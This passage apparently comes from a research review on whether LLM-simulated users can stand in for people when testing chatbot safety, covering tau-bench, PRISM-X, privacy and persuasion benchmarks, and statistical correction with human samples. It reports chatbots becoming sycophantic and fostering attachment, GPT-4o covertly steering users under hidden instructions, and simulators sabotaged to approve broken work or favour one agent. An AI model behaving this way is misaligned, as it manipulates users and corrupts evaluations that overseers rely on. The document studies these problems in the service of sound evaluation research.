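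These calibration errors are also less affected by regression to the mean, because Zhou, Sun and colleagues used all 165 tasks and defined each task's difficulty by the agent's average success across all the simulators. That average is much less noisy than five runs with one simulator.

Simulated users differ from people mostly in ways that make the agent's job easier. When GPT-4o acted as the user, 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. When the agent ran into trouble, people said things like "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologized and suggested something else. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave information in fragments and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and needed three. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one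 of them.

A lower success rate does not necessarily mean that a simulated user is more realistic. All four models trained specifically to simulate users or write like people produced lower success rates than people did. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following their instructions. UserLM, for instance, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

The benchmark may also measure success incorrectly. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures. A simulator could therefore match the human success rate on the benchmark perfectly without predicting whether customers get what they want.

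The gap between simulated and real customers may be wider than the study suggests, because its participants were playing a role. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that a simulated customer on τ-bench cannot decide against the goal it has been given. A real shopper can lose interest, but the study's participants, like the simulated customers, had a brief to complete. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also had GPT-5 check how well participants followed their instructions and kept only the conversations that passed. This filter probably removed some of the careless and uncooperative behavior that simulators fail to reproduce.

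### Prompts, personas and training on real messages

Describing the missing behavior in the prompt can correct some of a simulated user's visible habits but make the predicted outcomes worse. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This is one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might work.

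*AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar problem in conversational search, where simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message and real users wrote 12.8. Instructions to be terse and examples of real messages changed the averages, but a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones. Changing the model's weights closed the gap and was the only method that removed a bias in the evaluation.

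*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* avoids the problem of role-playing by starting from 1,000 conversations that people had with chatbots for their own purposes. A model summarizes what each person wanted, and a simulated user then pursues the same goal. The framework compares the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions:

- what the user asks for at each step (intent)
- how the user responds to the chatbot's answers (feedback)
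- emotion
- personal details (identity)
- what the user knows about the subject
- message length
- readability and vocabulary
- language errors

This comparison is less strict than those in the τ-bench studies because the simulated users all talked to GPT-4o-mini, while the real users had talked to various other chatbots. Some of the differences could therefore come from the chatbots, but the differences are large. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, and the prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The prompted simulators also gave much more positive feedback.

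More detailed personas widened the gap between the personal details that real and simulated users revealed. The researchers measured this gap as a distance, where lower is better. When they replaced "a human user" with a persona suited to the task, the distance rose from 50 to 78 for GPT-4o-mini, from 58 to 92 for GPT-5.2 and from 58 to 89 for Gemma 3. A model that receives a biography tends to recite it, whereas people seldom explain who they are to a chatbot. Richer personas made simulated patients' questionnaire answers more varied, but they can also make a conversation less realistic.

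UserLM came closest to real users on most of these dimensions but did badly in the τ-bench study, so how realistic a simulator is depends on the task. The difference may be partly because UserLM's developers trained it on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that also supplied some of the 1,000 real ones, and partly because τ-bench requires the user to follow a detailed brief, which UserLM does poorly.

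### Reactions to an unhelpful assistant

A safety evaluator needs simulated users who react realistically when the system behaves badly, including in ways they have not encountered before. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested this with online clothes shopping. They randomly assigned 897 people's shopping tasks to either a helpful assistant or one designed to misinterpret requests, wander off topic and search badly, which produced 4,146 conversations. People reported more frustration with the bad assistant (0.16 against 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 against 0.38).

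Meshi and colleagues built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. The first received only instructions, including one to quit if "overly annoyed". The second was also given three similar human conversations before each message, and the third was fine-tuned on the human conversations. In the main test, the second and third simulators had access only to conversations with the helpful assistant and then had to talk to the bad one. The researchers call this counterfactual validation.

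The instructed simulator largely failed to adapt. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), Google's summary of the work, describes it as staying "unnaturally polite and patient". The other two simulators became more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. The simulator that relied on examples also adapted in the opposite direction, from the bad assistant to the helpful one. This is good evidence that human data can teach a simulator something about how people react, as well as how they write.

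All three were still easy to recognize. A classifier trained on human and simulated conversations was right 99% of the time, and on average it gave the simulated conversations a 0.4% probability of being human. Even a simple classifier that used only words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. But a classifier trained on simulated conversations from only the instructed simulator labeled about 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human. Being labeled human is therefore weak evidence of realism unless the classifier was trained on similar simulators. It also matters less for an evaluation than reacting correctly.

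Another model read the transcripts of the simulated conversations and rated how frustrated the simulated users seemed. When it rated the human conversations, its ratings correlated at only about 0.17 with the frustration people reported, and human readers' ratings correlated at 0.12. The experiment therefore shows only that the better simulators' messages look frustrated in the same circumstances as people's messages do.

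This experiment is about service quality, not safety. People can usually tell when a shopping assistant is useless, but they may be satisfied with a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice. A simulator that learns to show annoyance at bad service may still follow bad medical advice more or less often than people do.

### Sycophancy and emotional attachment

The experiment most relevant to safety is in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which: a standard Llama model, one given information about the person in its prompt, and two fine-tuned on the earlier ratings, one of them adapted separately to each person. The conversations covered an open topic, personal values, a controversial subject and emotional wellbeing. The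 researchers then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment as each participant, giving it the person's demographic details and what they had written about their values and the AI behavior they wanted.

The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as people did, and the models' estimated strengths correlated at 0.98 between the two groups. With only four models, a high correlation is not very surprising, but a developer who wanted to know which model people prefer would have got the right answer. In a second version, GPT-4o read the participants' own conversations instead of holding new ones. The correlation was then 0.99, but GPT-4o swapped the top two models, which were nearly tied in people's rankings.

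The simulated users were much worse at predicting a particular person's preferences. One can test this by checking whether the person and their simulated counterpart preferred the same model in each pair.

| Basis for the ranking | Same preference within a pair | Same favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 61% | 40% |
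| The person's own ratings | 79% | 69% |

Errors about individuals can cancel out in the overall ranking, as GPT-4o's bias toward the first model listed did. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as the best in 44.9% of cases and the one listed last in only 7.2%. People had no such strong preference. The researchers had randomized the order, so each model benefited equally from the bias. Without randomization, the simulated ranking would have largely reflected the order of the list.

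The simulated users also brought up different subjects. People discussed abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and recent news, whereas GPT-4o tended to raise topics like remote work and universal basic income. Simulated conversations resembled one another much more than conversations with people did, and the difference was greatest when the topic was emotional wellbeing. A mental health evaluation that uses such simulated users could therefore miss most of what people would discuss with the chatbot, even if it included thousands of conversations.

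Several of the comparisons concern behavior that can harm users. Fine-tuning on people's ratings made the models more sycophantic and more "relationship-seeking" (acting more like a friend than a tool). People tended to reward both traits. Simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as much as people did, so a simulation would have revealed that incentive. But they valued relationship-seeking less than people did, so a developer who relied on simulated users could underestimate how strongly human ratings push a model towards encouraging attachment.

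The four models were also more sycophantic towards simulated users than towards people, by 0.41 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Simulated users thus made the models look worse than they were with people, whereas most simulators in the τ-bench study made the agent look better. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that simulated users always bias results in the same direction.

The largest difference was in how conversations developed. Kirk and colleagues had a model score every turn, then estimated how one side's behavior predicted the other side's next turn. A positive estimate means that more of a trait on one side predicted more of it on the other.

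| Trait and direction | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, model to user | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Sycophancy, user to model | 0.151 | −0.084 |
| Relationship-seeking, model to user | 0.074 | −0.016 |
| Relationship-seeking, user to model | 0.139 | −0.084 |

With people, sycophancy on each side tended to increase with sycophancy on the other, and the same was true of relationship-seeking. With simulated users, the models showed less of each trait as the user showed more. These are statistical associations, and the simulated users started much higher on both traits, which may have left less room for escalation. GPT-4o with a written persona is also a fairly basic simulator by current standards. Still, harm from a companion or therapy chatbot may come from this kind of gradual escalation. An evaluation with these simulated users could overstate a model's sycophancy in a typical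 reply but miss its tendency to become more sycophantic as a person responds.

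## Whether questionnaire fidelity carries over to behaviour

A simulator that answers questionnaires as people do may not act as they do when something is at stake. Privacy is a good test case because people tend to act less cautiously than they say they would. A simulated user that always acted on its stated concerns would therefore be unrealistic, even if its questionnaire answers closely matched people's.

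Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, built a benchmark called SP-ABCBench from 15 studies of people. It has 30 tests of three kinds:

- Attitude (4 tests): simulated respondents fill in established questionnaires, and the benchmark compares their scores with published human scores.
- Behavior (11 tests): simulated people choose what to do in a described situation, such as whether to answer a sensitive question honestly. The situation comes in two versions, and the test is whether the difference between them has the effect it had on people.
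- Coherence (15 tests): answers should relate to one another as they do among people. For example, those who worry more about privacy should see more risk in sharing data.

The researchers tested 12 models with four kinds of persona. The simplest gives only sex, age, education and income, and the second adds an invented life story. The third also describes the person's general attitude to security and privacy, and the fourth instead describes traits relevant to the particular test, such as quickly accepting an app's requests for data.

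With the simplest persona, the models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100 across all the tests. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-4.1 came last with 50.4, while GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61.0.

### How to read the behavior scores

Each behavior score depends on a ratio, r. This is how often simulated people do something in the version where real people did it more, divided by how often they do it in the other version:

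score = 50 × r, if r is at most 1

score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100), if r is above 1, up to a maximum of 100

A score of 50 therefore means that the difference between the versions had no effect, and a lower score means that the effect was reversed. The formula does not include the size of the human effect, so if 70% of people disclosed something in one version and 50% in the other, a simulation with exactly those percentages would score only 54. To score 95, the disclosure rate in the first version would have to be about 63 times the rate in the second.

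Li and colleagues report scores above 95 on some behavior tests, but such scores show that the simulated effect was very large and in the right direction, not that it closely matched the effect in people. In one test, none of 100 simulated people gave real information on a sign-up page without a link to a privacy policy, and 79 did when the page had one. The formula would give that result the maximum score whatever the size of the effect among real people.

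Attitude scores use a different formula, 100 × (1 − |d|/2), where d is the gap between the simulated and human averages in standard deviations. With the simplest persona, the average attitude score was 65.9, or a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, and the average behavior score was 56.1. Because the two formulas differ, the lower behavior score does not show that the models simulate behavior worse than attitudes.

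### Attitude scores do not predict behavior scores

A further question is whether the personas that improve attitude scores also improve behavior scores. The table shows averages for four models. In the last two columns, the prompt also included an instruction to answer like a typical person who balances convenience, effort, trust and risk.

| Persona | Attitude | Behavior | Attitude, with added prompt | Behavior, with added prompt |
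|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 57.8 | 56.5 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| Life story | 65.8 | 56.3 | 59.0 | 61.5 |
| Life story and general privacy attitudes | 69.7 | 56.5 | 67.6 | 60.9 |
| Life story and traits for the test | 50.3 | 61.8 | 56.6 | 61.7 |

Without the added prompt, the first three personas differ by up to 12 points on attitude but hardly at all on behavior. The fourth has the worst attitude score and the best behavior score. The two scores correlate at −0.82 across the four personas without the added prompt and at 0.41 with it. Four personas are too few for either correlation to mean much, but nothing here suggests that choosing a persona by its questionnaire scores would produce realistic behavior. Among the models, GPT-4.1 Nano did best on attitude and Gemini 3.0 Flash on behavior.

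The added prompt mostly raised behaviour scores and lowered attitude scores. One simulated person, when asked whether it was extremely motivated to keep its accounts safe, answered 5 out of 5 without the prompt and 3 with it, citing convenience. Real respondents tend to give the more idealistic answer. The prompt made the models "reason more like people act, not like people say they would act", so they matched people's behaviour better but their questionnaire answers worse.

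### A reversed privacy effect

In one of the original experiments, people disclosed more sensitive information on a casual-looking quiz page than on a professional-looking survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced the direction of this effect with the demographic persona but reversed it with the persona written for the test. With the latter, it scored 1.05, meaning its simulated people disclosed information nearly 50 times as often on the professional page as on the casual one.

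With the tailored persona, the model's answers expressed suspicion of the quiz ("I don't know who's asking these questions") but not of the formal survey. This is a sensible reaction, but people reacted the opposite way. An evaluator who tested a playful companion app on these simulated users might conclude that the playful design protects privacy, when it probably leads real people to reveal more. This kind of persona had the best average behavior score, so a good average does not rule out a reversal on the specific test an evaluator relies on.

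Li and colleagues also describe reversals of the "control paradox", in which people reveal more when they can decide which of their answers to publish. These reversals are less clear because, in the benchmark's description, the test score is disclosure with little control divided by disclosure with a lot of control. The human effect would therefore give a ratio below 1 and count as a reversal. If the researchers calculated the scores that way, the low-scoring simulations were the ones that behaved like people.

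In all the behavior tests, the model chooses from a short list of actions, with no consequences for itself. These tests are closer to a questionnaire than to a conversation in which a chatbot tries to change someone's mind.

### Similar average changes in belief

Suppose a chatbot spreads a false claim. Two of ten people increase their belief in it by 50 points on a 100-point scale, and the other eight don't change their minds. If ten simulated users each increase their belief by 10 points, the average change is 10 points in both groups. But if people act on the claim only after moving by at least 30 points, the chatbot harms two of the ten people and none of the simulated users.

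Real changes in belief can be similarly uneven. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 try to persuade people and asked them after each of its messages how much they agreed with a claim. A statistical procedure split 84 people into 44 who moved by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 40 who moved by 0.44. The overall average, about 0.23, describes neither group. (The procedure would find a low and a high group in most data, so this does not prove that there are two distinct types of people.)

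*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared individual people with their simulated counterparts. The researchers asked 391 UK participants for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models then predicted each participant's final view on a five-point scale, given the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and initial view, and the same comments.

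| Model | Average difference (human minus simulated) | Average size of individual errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

GPT-5 Mini matched the average almost perfectly because its errors in the two directions cancelled out. It was wrong about individuals by 0.82 points on average, more than any other model except Llama. Only Llama's average difference was statistically significant. Avoiding a significant difference was fairly easy, since the models knew where each person started and the comments changed the overall distribution of views only slightly.

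The models changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. The wording of the topic also affected some models more than it affected people. When the statement was in favor of a universal basic income, Gemini's simulated participants lowered their support by 0.54 points after reading the comments, but when it was against one, they lowered it by only 0.05. People's support fell by about 0.4 either way. The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing barely correlated with people's, although people also disagreed with each other.

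When the models in the study had to guess participants' initial views from their other details, they produced too few extreme views, and all six then had a significant bias in the final views. Accurate initial answers thus improved the average result considerably, but they did not prevent large errors about individuals. Removing the demographic and personality details had no consistent effect in the three models tested.

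### Simulated people with an explicit belief state

Moore and colleagues call their framework PersuasionTrace. It includes a simulated person whose beliefs a program tracks separately from the language model, in a network of related beliefs. For example, believing that short videos damage attention makes it more likely that someone believes social media makes people stupid. The program responds to each persuasive message in three steps:

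1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments and identifies which beliefs each one concerns.
2. The program raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs, depending on the argument's relevance and on whether the simulated person responds most to logic, emotion or authority.
3. The language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

GPT-5.4 rated how human the conversations and belief changes looked in 50 conversations from each group. Simulated people with explicit beliefs scored 81, real people 80, and ordinary simulated people 64 to 65. Describing the belief network in the prompt did not help, so the improvement seems to come from having the program update the beliefs.

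But these are an AI judge's impressions, not a measure of accuracy. In a separate test on one claim, the researchers compared the simulators' beliefs after the conversation with those of people who had started from similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 with explicit beliefs, 0.145 for both ordinary simulators, and 0.151 when they used another person's answers as the prediction. This measure can favor simulators that vary too little, because a typical answer is usually closer to a randomly chosen person's answer than a second random person's answer is. The simulators' lower error therefore doesn't mean they were more human than people.

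Another test used a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. The ordinary simulated people moved more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments, while the one with explicit beliefs moved less. Among six persuaders, including several leading models, the repeater ranked first or second with the ordinary simulated people and last with the one with explicit beliefs. An evaluator looking for the most manipulative chatbot could therefore get very different rankings depending on the simulator. Real people would plausibly resist the repeater, but the researchers did not test this.

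### Pushing back against an assistant

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, November 2026) compared how real and simulated users respond to a chatbot, using 1,777 real WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed with something the user believed. GPT-6 Luna wrote a simulated version of the user's next message. Another model then judged whether the real and simulated messages pushed back, either by doubting or rejecting what the assistant had said or by insisting on the user's own view.

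Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time when the assistant had disagreed with them and 8.2% when it had agreed. Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Separating whether the assistant agreed with the user from whether its position was correct helps explain this difference.

| Assistant's reply | Real users who pushed back | Luna's messages that pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the user and is right | 19% | 21% |
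| Disagrees with the user and is wrong | 24% | 49% |
| Agrees with the user and is right | 7% | 16% |
| Agrees with the user and is wrong | 12% | 58% |

Real users reacted mainly to disagreement, while Luna reacted mainly to mistakes. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user repeated the claim, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

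The evidence that Luna reacts too little to stance is weaker than the first comparison suggests. After a disagreement, Luna often wrote something like "I meant ...", which was not counted as pushback. Of the messages like this that Huang had an AI model check, about half were ways of insisting. Counting half of all such messages as pushback shrinks the gap between Luna and real users from 12 percentage points to about 5, and counting all of them removes it. The difference in reactions to mistakes remained under every definition of pushback.

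However, a model from the same family as Luna judged which positions were correct, so "wrong" partly means wrong according to GPT. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged about 150 of the disagreements instead, mistakes roughly doubled the rate of pushback both for real users (from 14% to 27%) and for Luna (from 25% to 50%). The most striking figure, the 58% in the last row, was not checked this way. No human labeled any of the data for the study, and the conversations were not randomly assigned to agreement or disagreement.

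Two other simulators, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, responded to the assistant's stance about as strongly as people did, but they pushed back far too often, in up to 50% of cases after a disagreement. Showing Luna real users' replies to similar messages brought its overall rate of pushback closer to the human rate but did not make it more sensitive to the assistant's stance.

The simulation improved when the prompt told Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. The effect of stance became about as large as among real users. Almost all of the change came from cases where the assistant had agreed with a user's mistake. Luna pushed back in 41% of these, down from 57%, so it still often corrected the user it was playing. When the assistant disagreed and Luna had reason to think the disagreement was wrong, Luna disputed it 52% of the time,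 compared with 54% before. Because the prompt told Luna to react to agreement, the improvement may only show that Luna followed that instruction.

### When harm depends on being misled

Excess knowledge in simulated users matters most when a chatbot can harm people only by misleading them. In the last row of the table, 88% of real users who replied did not object when the assistant agreed with their mistake, compared with 42% of Luna's messages. If the mistake concerned the dose of a medicine, most of the simulated users would have prompted the chatbot to reconsider, unlike most real users, so an evaluation with these simulated users could make the chatbot look safer than it is.

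Sycophancy tests also depend on how simulated users behave, since they need users who are wrong and keep insisting to see whether the assistant gives in. If a simulated user pushes back mainly when the assistant is wrong, the test instead measures whether the assistant accepts correction, as it should.

Compliance, as in the cooperative simulated customers of the shopping experiments, can have the opposite effect, because a compliant user follows bad advice that a person would ignore. The two faults may even cancel out. Suppose that anyone who notices bad advice rejects it, and that two invented chatbots produce these results:

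| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error: notice it | 10% | 50% |
| Factual error: follow it if they don't notice | 50% | 90% |
| Factual error: harmed | 45% | 45% |
| Emotional pressure: notice it | 0% | 0% |
| Emotional pressure: follow it if they don't notice | 50% | 90% |
| Emotional pressure: harmed | 50% | 90% |

The simulated users give exactly the right harm rate for the first chatbot, which makes factual errors, but nearly double the true rate for the second, which uses emotional pressure that nobody notices. A developer who had checked the simulator only on the first chatbot would have no warning of this error. Both faults affect P(harm | x), the part of the harm formula that a match in questionnaire scores does not determine.

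Simulated users may also respond too little to emotional pressure. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) gave eight models real arguments from a Reddit forum where people say whether a reply has changed their mind. The models played the original poster, but their answers agreed only slightly with what that person had reported (kappa 0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility.

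Models do somewhat better when they read a conversation instead of taking part in it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, GPT-4o had hidden instructions to steer them, for example towards spending more or depending on the chatbot. Four models then predicted each person's final belief from the conversation and the person's initial belief. Their predicted changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46 with the real changes. But the best model's typical error was 20 points on a 100-point scale, only slightly better than the roughly 22 points from predicting the average change for everyone. A simulated user's task is harder because it must also produce the person's side of the conversation.

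### How much the evidence says about the link

Most of these studies measure behaviour without checking whether the same simulators answer questionnaires as people do. They show that simulated behaviour can be inaccurate, but not whether a closer questionnaire match would improve it.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) directly tests part of the link between questionnaire answers and behaviour. It gave models an agreeable or a self-controlled persona, then measured their questionnaire answers and their behaviour in tests of sycophancy and risk-taking. The personas changed the answers but had little or inconsistent effect on the behaviour. If the same is true of simulated patients, a persona could pass a depression questionnaire and still talk to a chatbot much as the model would without it.

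*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found a similar gap in models that were not simulating anyone. The models' descriptions of their own behavior correlated at only 0.09 with human ratings of it. For responsiveness, one of the five traits, the correlation was 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but 0.18 with human ratings. AI judges may therefore find a simulator's answers and behavior more consistent than people would, which is a reason for caution about the studies above that relied on AI judges.

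Comparisons between tasks also suggest that questionnaires are easier to simulate than behavior. Across 20 datasets, *SimBench* (2025) found that models were best at simulating stated opinions and worse at simulating choices, such as those involving risk. Even the best models did very badly on conspiratorial beliefs and Machiavellianism, often worse than giving every answer the same probability. A safety evaluator might particularly want simulated users with these traits. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites scores of 0.80 on a personality questionnaire and 0.66 in economic games for Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations, both relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers.

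Improving a simulator's questionnaire answers and checking whether its behavior also improves is more informative than measuring the gap between the two tasks, which could simply mean that behavior is harder to predict. When Park and colleagues added interviews and survey answers to demographic personas, predictions improved for the survey but not for the games. Across the personas in SP-ABCBench, better attitude scores did not bring better behavior scores either. These results count against assuming that better questionnaire answers lead to more realistic behavior, but they come from a handful of persona types and from single choices. Neither study tested whether simulators with better questionnaire answers also behave more realistically in a long conversation with a chatbot.

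## Study designs that could justify using simulated users

How much evidence a developer needs before relying on simulated users depends on what the developer wants to conclude.

### Four uses and the evidence for each

| Use | Example of a claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | The chatbot can reply harmfully to something a person might write | Experts confirm that the message is plausible and the reply harmful |
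| Ranking chatbots | Chatbot A harms fewer users than chatbot B | Simulated users put several chatbots in the same order as people do |
| Estimating a harm rate | About 5% of users come to harm | Outcomes for a random sample of the intended users |
| Certifying that harm is rare | Fewer than 1% of users come to harm | Enough people to rule out a higher rate |

A search for failures needs the least evidence that simulated users behave like real ones. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulated user has a hidden adversarial goal and plans each message to steer the conversation towards it. Five internal experts rated how realistic the simulated users were. Like SIM-VAIL, this design can reveal failures but not how often real users would encounter them. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, because the simulated users may never bring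 up the subject that would cause one.

Realistic behavior does not guarantee that a simulator will even put chatbots in the right order. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, sabotaged a simulator in ten ways, for example by telling it to approve broken work or to go easy on one particular AI agent. They then checked whether three published sets of realism measures gave the sabotaged versions lower scores. Each set detected five or six of the ten, but none detected the favoritism, although it changed the agents' ranks. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but this is less impressive because they designed both the measures and the sabotage, and a drop in any one measure counted as detection.

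They also tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps and games. The simulator that behaved most like the users was not the one that came closest to their ranking of the agents. A developer who wants to rank chatbots with a simulator should therefore compare its ranking of several chatbots with the ranking from real users. Chatbots that are nearly equal will be the hardest to rank. Hullman and colleagues describe four simulated experiments in which a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

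An estimated harm rate has to be accurate in absolute terms. In *AutoSim*, a prompted simulator retrieved a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users of a search system found none, an error large enough to change a deployment decision. The researchers could detect it only because they had data from real users.

Certifying that harm is rare is the most demanding use. If the true harm rate were 1%, a study of 299 people would still have a 5% chance of finding no harm. A developer therefore needs at least 299 people, all unharmed, to rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

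*Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats certification as a hypothesis test that presumes a model is unreliable until the data show otherwise. An imperfect AI judge scores a large set of replies, and the method adjusts the pass mark for the judge's errors and for the uncertainty of estimating them from a small calibration set. A developer could try the same method with simulated users in place of the judge. But if harm is rare, a small calibration set of real users will include hardly anyone who came to harm, so the developer could not tell whether simulated users come to harm in the same situations.

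### Replacing people or correcting the simulation

Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways of drawing conclusions about people from simulations. The first, validate-then-simulate, is to treat simulated and human participants as interchangeable once their results agree. The second, which they call statistical calibration, is to assume the simulation is wrong, measure its error on a sample of people, and correct for it.

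Hullman and colleagues borrow two conditions from econometrics for treating a model as interchangeable with people. First, the model's training data must not include the scenarios the researcher wants to generalize to. This is hard to verify for the largest commercial models, since their developers typically don't publish the training data. Second, replacing people with the model must leave the quantity of interest unchanged. They consider this much harder to show, and point out that a researcher who could be confident of it would no longer need the simulation.

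Calibration requires a random sample of people from the population of interest, and the developer must not have used their data to build or tune the simulator. The simulation does not have to be accurate. The correction applies only to the chatbot those people used, because a new version may mislead people in ways that simulated users resist, or the reverse.

### A worked correction

Suppose 10,200 people waiting for therapy have each filled in an intake form. A developer builds a simulated user from each form and has it talk to a chatbot for depression. The developer also picks 200 of the people at random to use the chatbot under supervision. A session counts as harmful if the user ends it planning to follow advice that a clinician considers unsuitable. The clinician then corrects that advice.

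In the 10,000 cases without a human session, 8% of simulated users come to harm. In the 200 paired cases, 15% of the people and 9% of their simulated counterparts do. The corrected estimate is

corrected rate = simulated rate in the 10,000 cases + (people's rate − simulated rate in the 200 pairs)

= 8% + (15% − 9%) = 14%

The simulation understates harm by 6 points where the developer can check it, so the formula adds 6 points to the rest. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, explain that this estimate is right on average however bad the simulation is, but that it can be less precise than using the people alone. Its standard error is

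√((σ_P² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Pσ_S)/n + σ_S²/N)

Here n is 200 and N is 10,000. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with rate p is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.357 for the people (σ_P) and 0.286 for the simulated users (σ_S). The correlation ρ measures how closely harm to people matches harm to their simulated counterparts. If ρ is 0.3, the person and the simulated counterpart are both harmed in about 9 of the 200 pairs.

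The standard error is then about 2.7 percentage points. The 200 people alone would give an estimate of 15% with a standard error of 2.5 points, so adding 10,000 simulated sessions makes the result less precise. With such a weak correlation, subtracting the simulated outcomes adds more noise than it removes.

The solution in *PPI++* (2023) is to give the simulation a weight, λ:

weighted rate = people's rate + λ × (simulated rate in the 10,000 cases − simulated rate in the 200 pairs)

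λ = ρ × (σ_P/σ_S) / (1 + n/N)

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the simulation. In the example, the best weight is about 0.37, so the estimate is 15% + 0.37 × (8% − 9%), or 14.6%, with a standard error of about 2.4 points.

The simulation contributes only the part in brackets. Simulated harm was 1 point higher in the 200 pairs than in the other cases, which suggests that the 200 people happened to be slightly more vulnerable than the rest of the waiting list. The formula lowers their harm rate a little to allow for this.

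### Why correlation sets the gain

When simulated cases are plentiful, the variance of the weighted estimate is approximately

(σ_P²/n) × (1 − ρ²)

The simulated harm rate does not appear in this formula. The next table gives the results for the same example with different correlations.

| Correlation | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, best weight | Number of people who would be as informative without a simulation |
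|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 points | 2.5 points | 200 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 points | 2.4 points | 219 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 points | 2.0 points | 309 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 10,000 simulated sessions are worth 19 extra people.

A simulator may match the human harm rate and still be useless for this purpose. If 15% of both simulated users and people come to harm, but in unrelated cases, the correlation between simulated and human outcomes is 0, and the simulation adds nothing. If simulated users instead come to harm in half of the cases in which people do, and in no others, their harm rate is only 7.5%, but the correlation is 0.68, and 200 people with the simulation are as informative as about 360 without it.

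A match in questionnaire scores is even weaker evidence about the gain. If a developer shuffled the simulated respondents so that each one stood in for the wrong person, the score distributions would still match perfectly, but the correlation between outcomes would fall to about zero.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to plan studies. If a study would need n* human ratings without AI data, adding AI data can't reduce that number below n* × (1 − ρ²). Kim writes about AI judges that rate a system's replies, but the calculation also works for simulated users. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, a study that needs 200 people would still need at least 182. If the correlation were 0.84, 65 people and 2,000 simulated cases would be enough.

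Gains in practice have been modest. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reported biases of 24% to 86% in simulated survey results. Correction reduced the bias to below 5% but increased the effective sample size by at most 14%. Krsteski and colleagues also found that a developer with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them to correct the simulation rather than to fine-tune it. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275.

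For many questions, the best weight is zero. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found this for 26 of 68 questions that GPT-4o answered as particular people, even though GPT-4o agreed with those people fairly well on average. The same was true of 40 of 133 questions in a political survey with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

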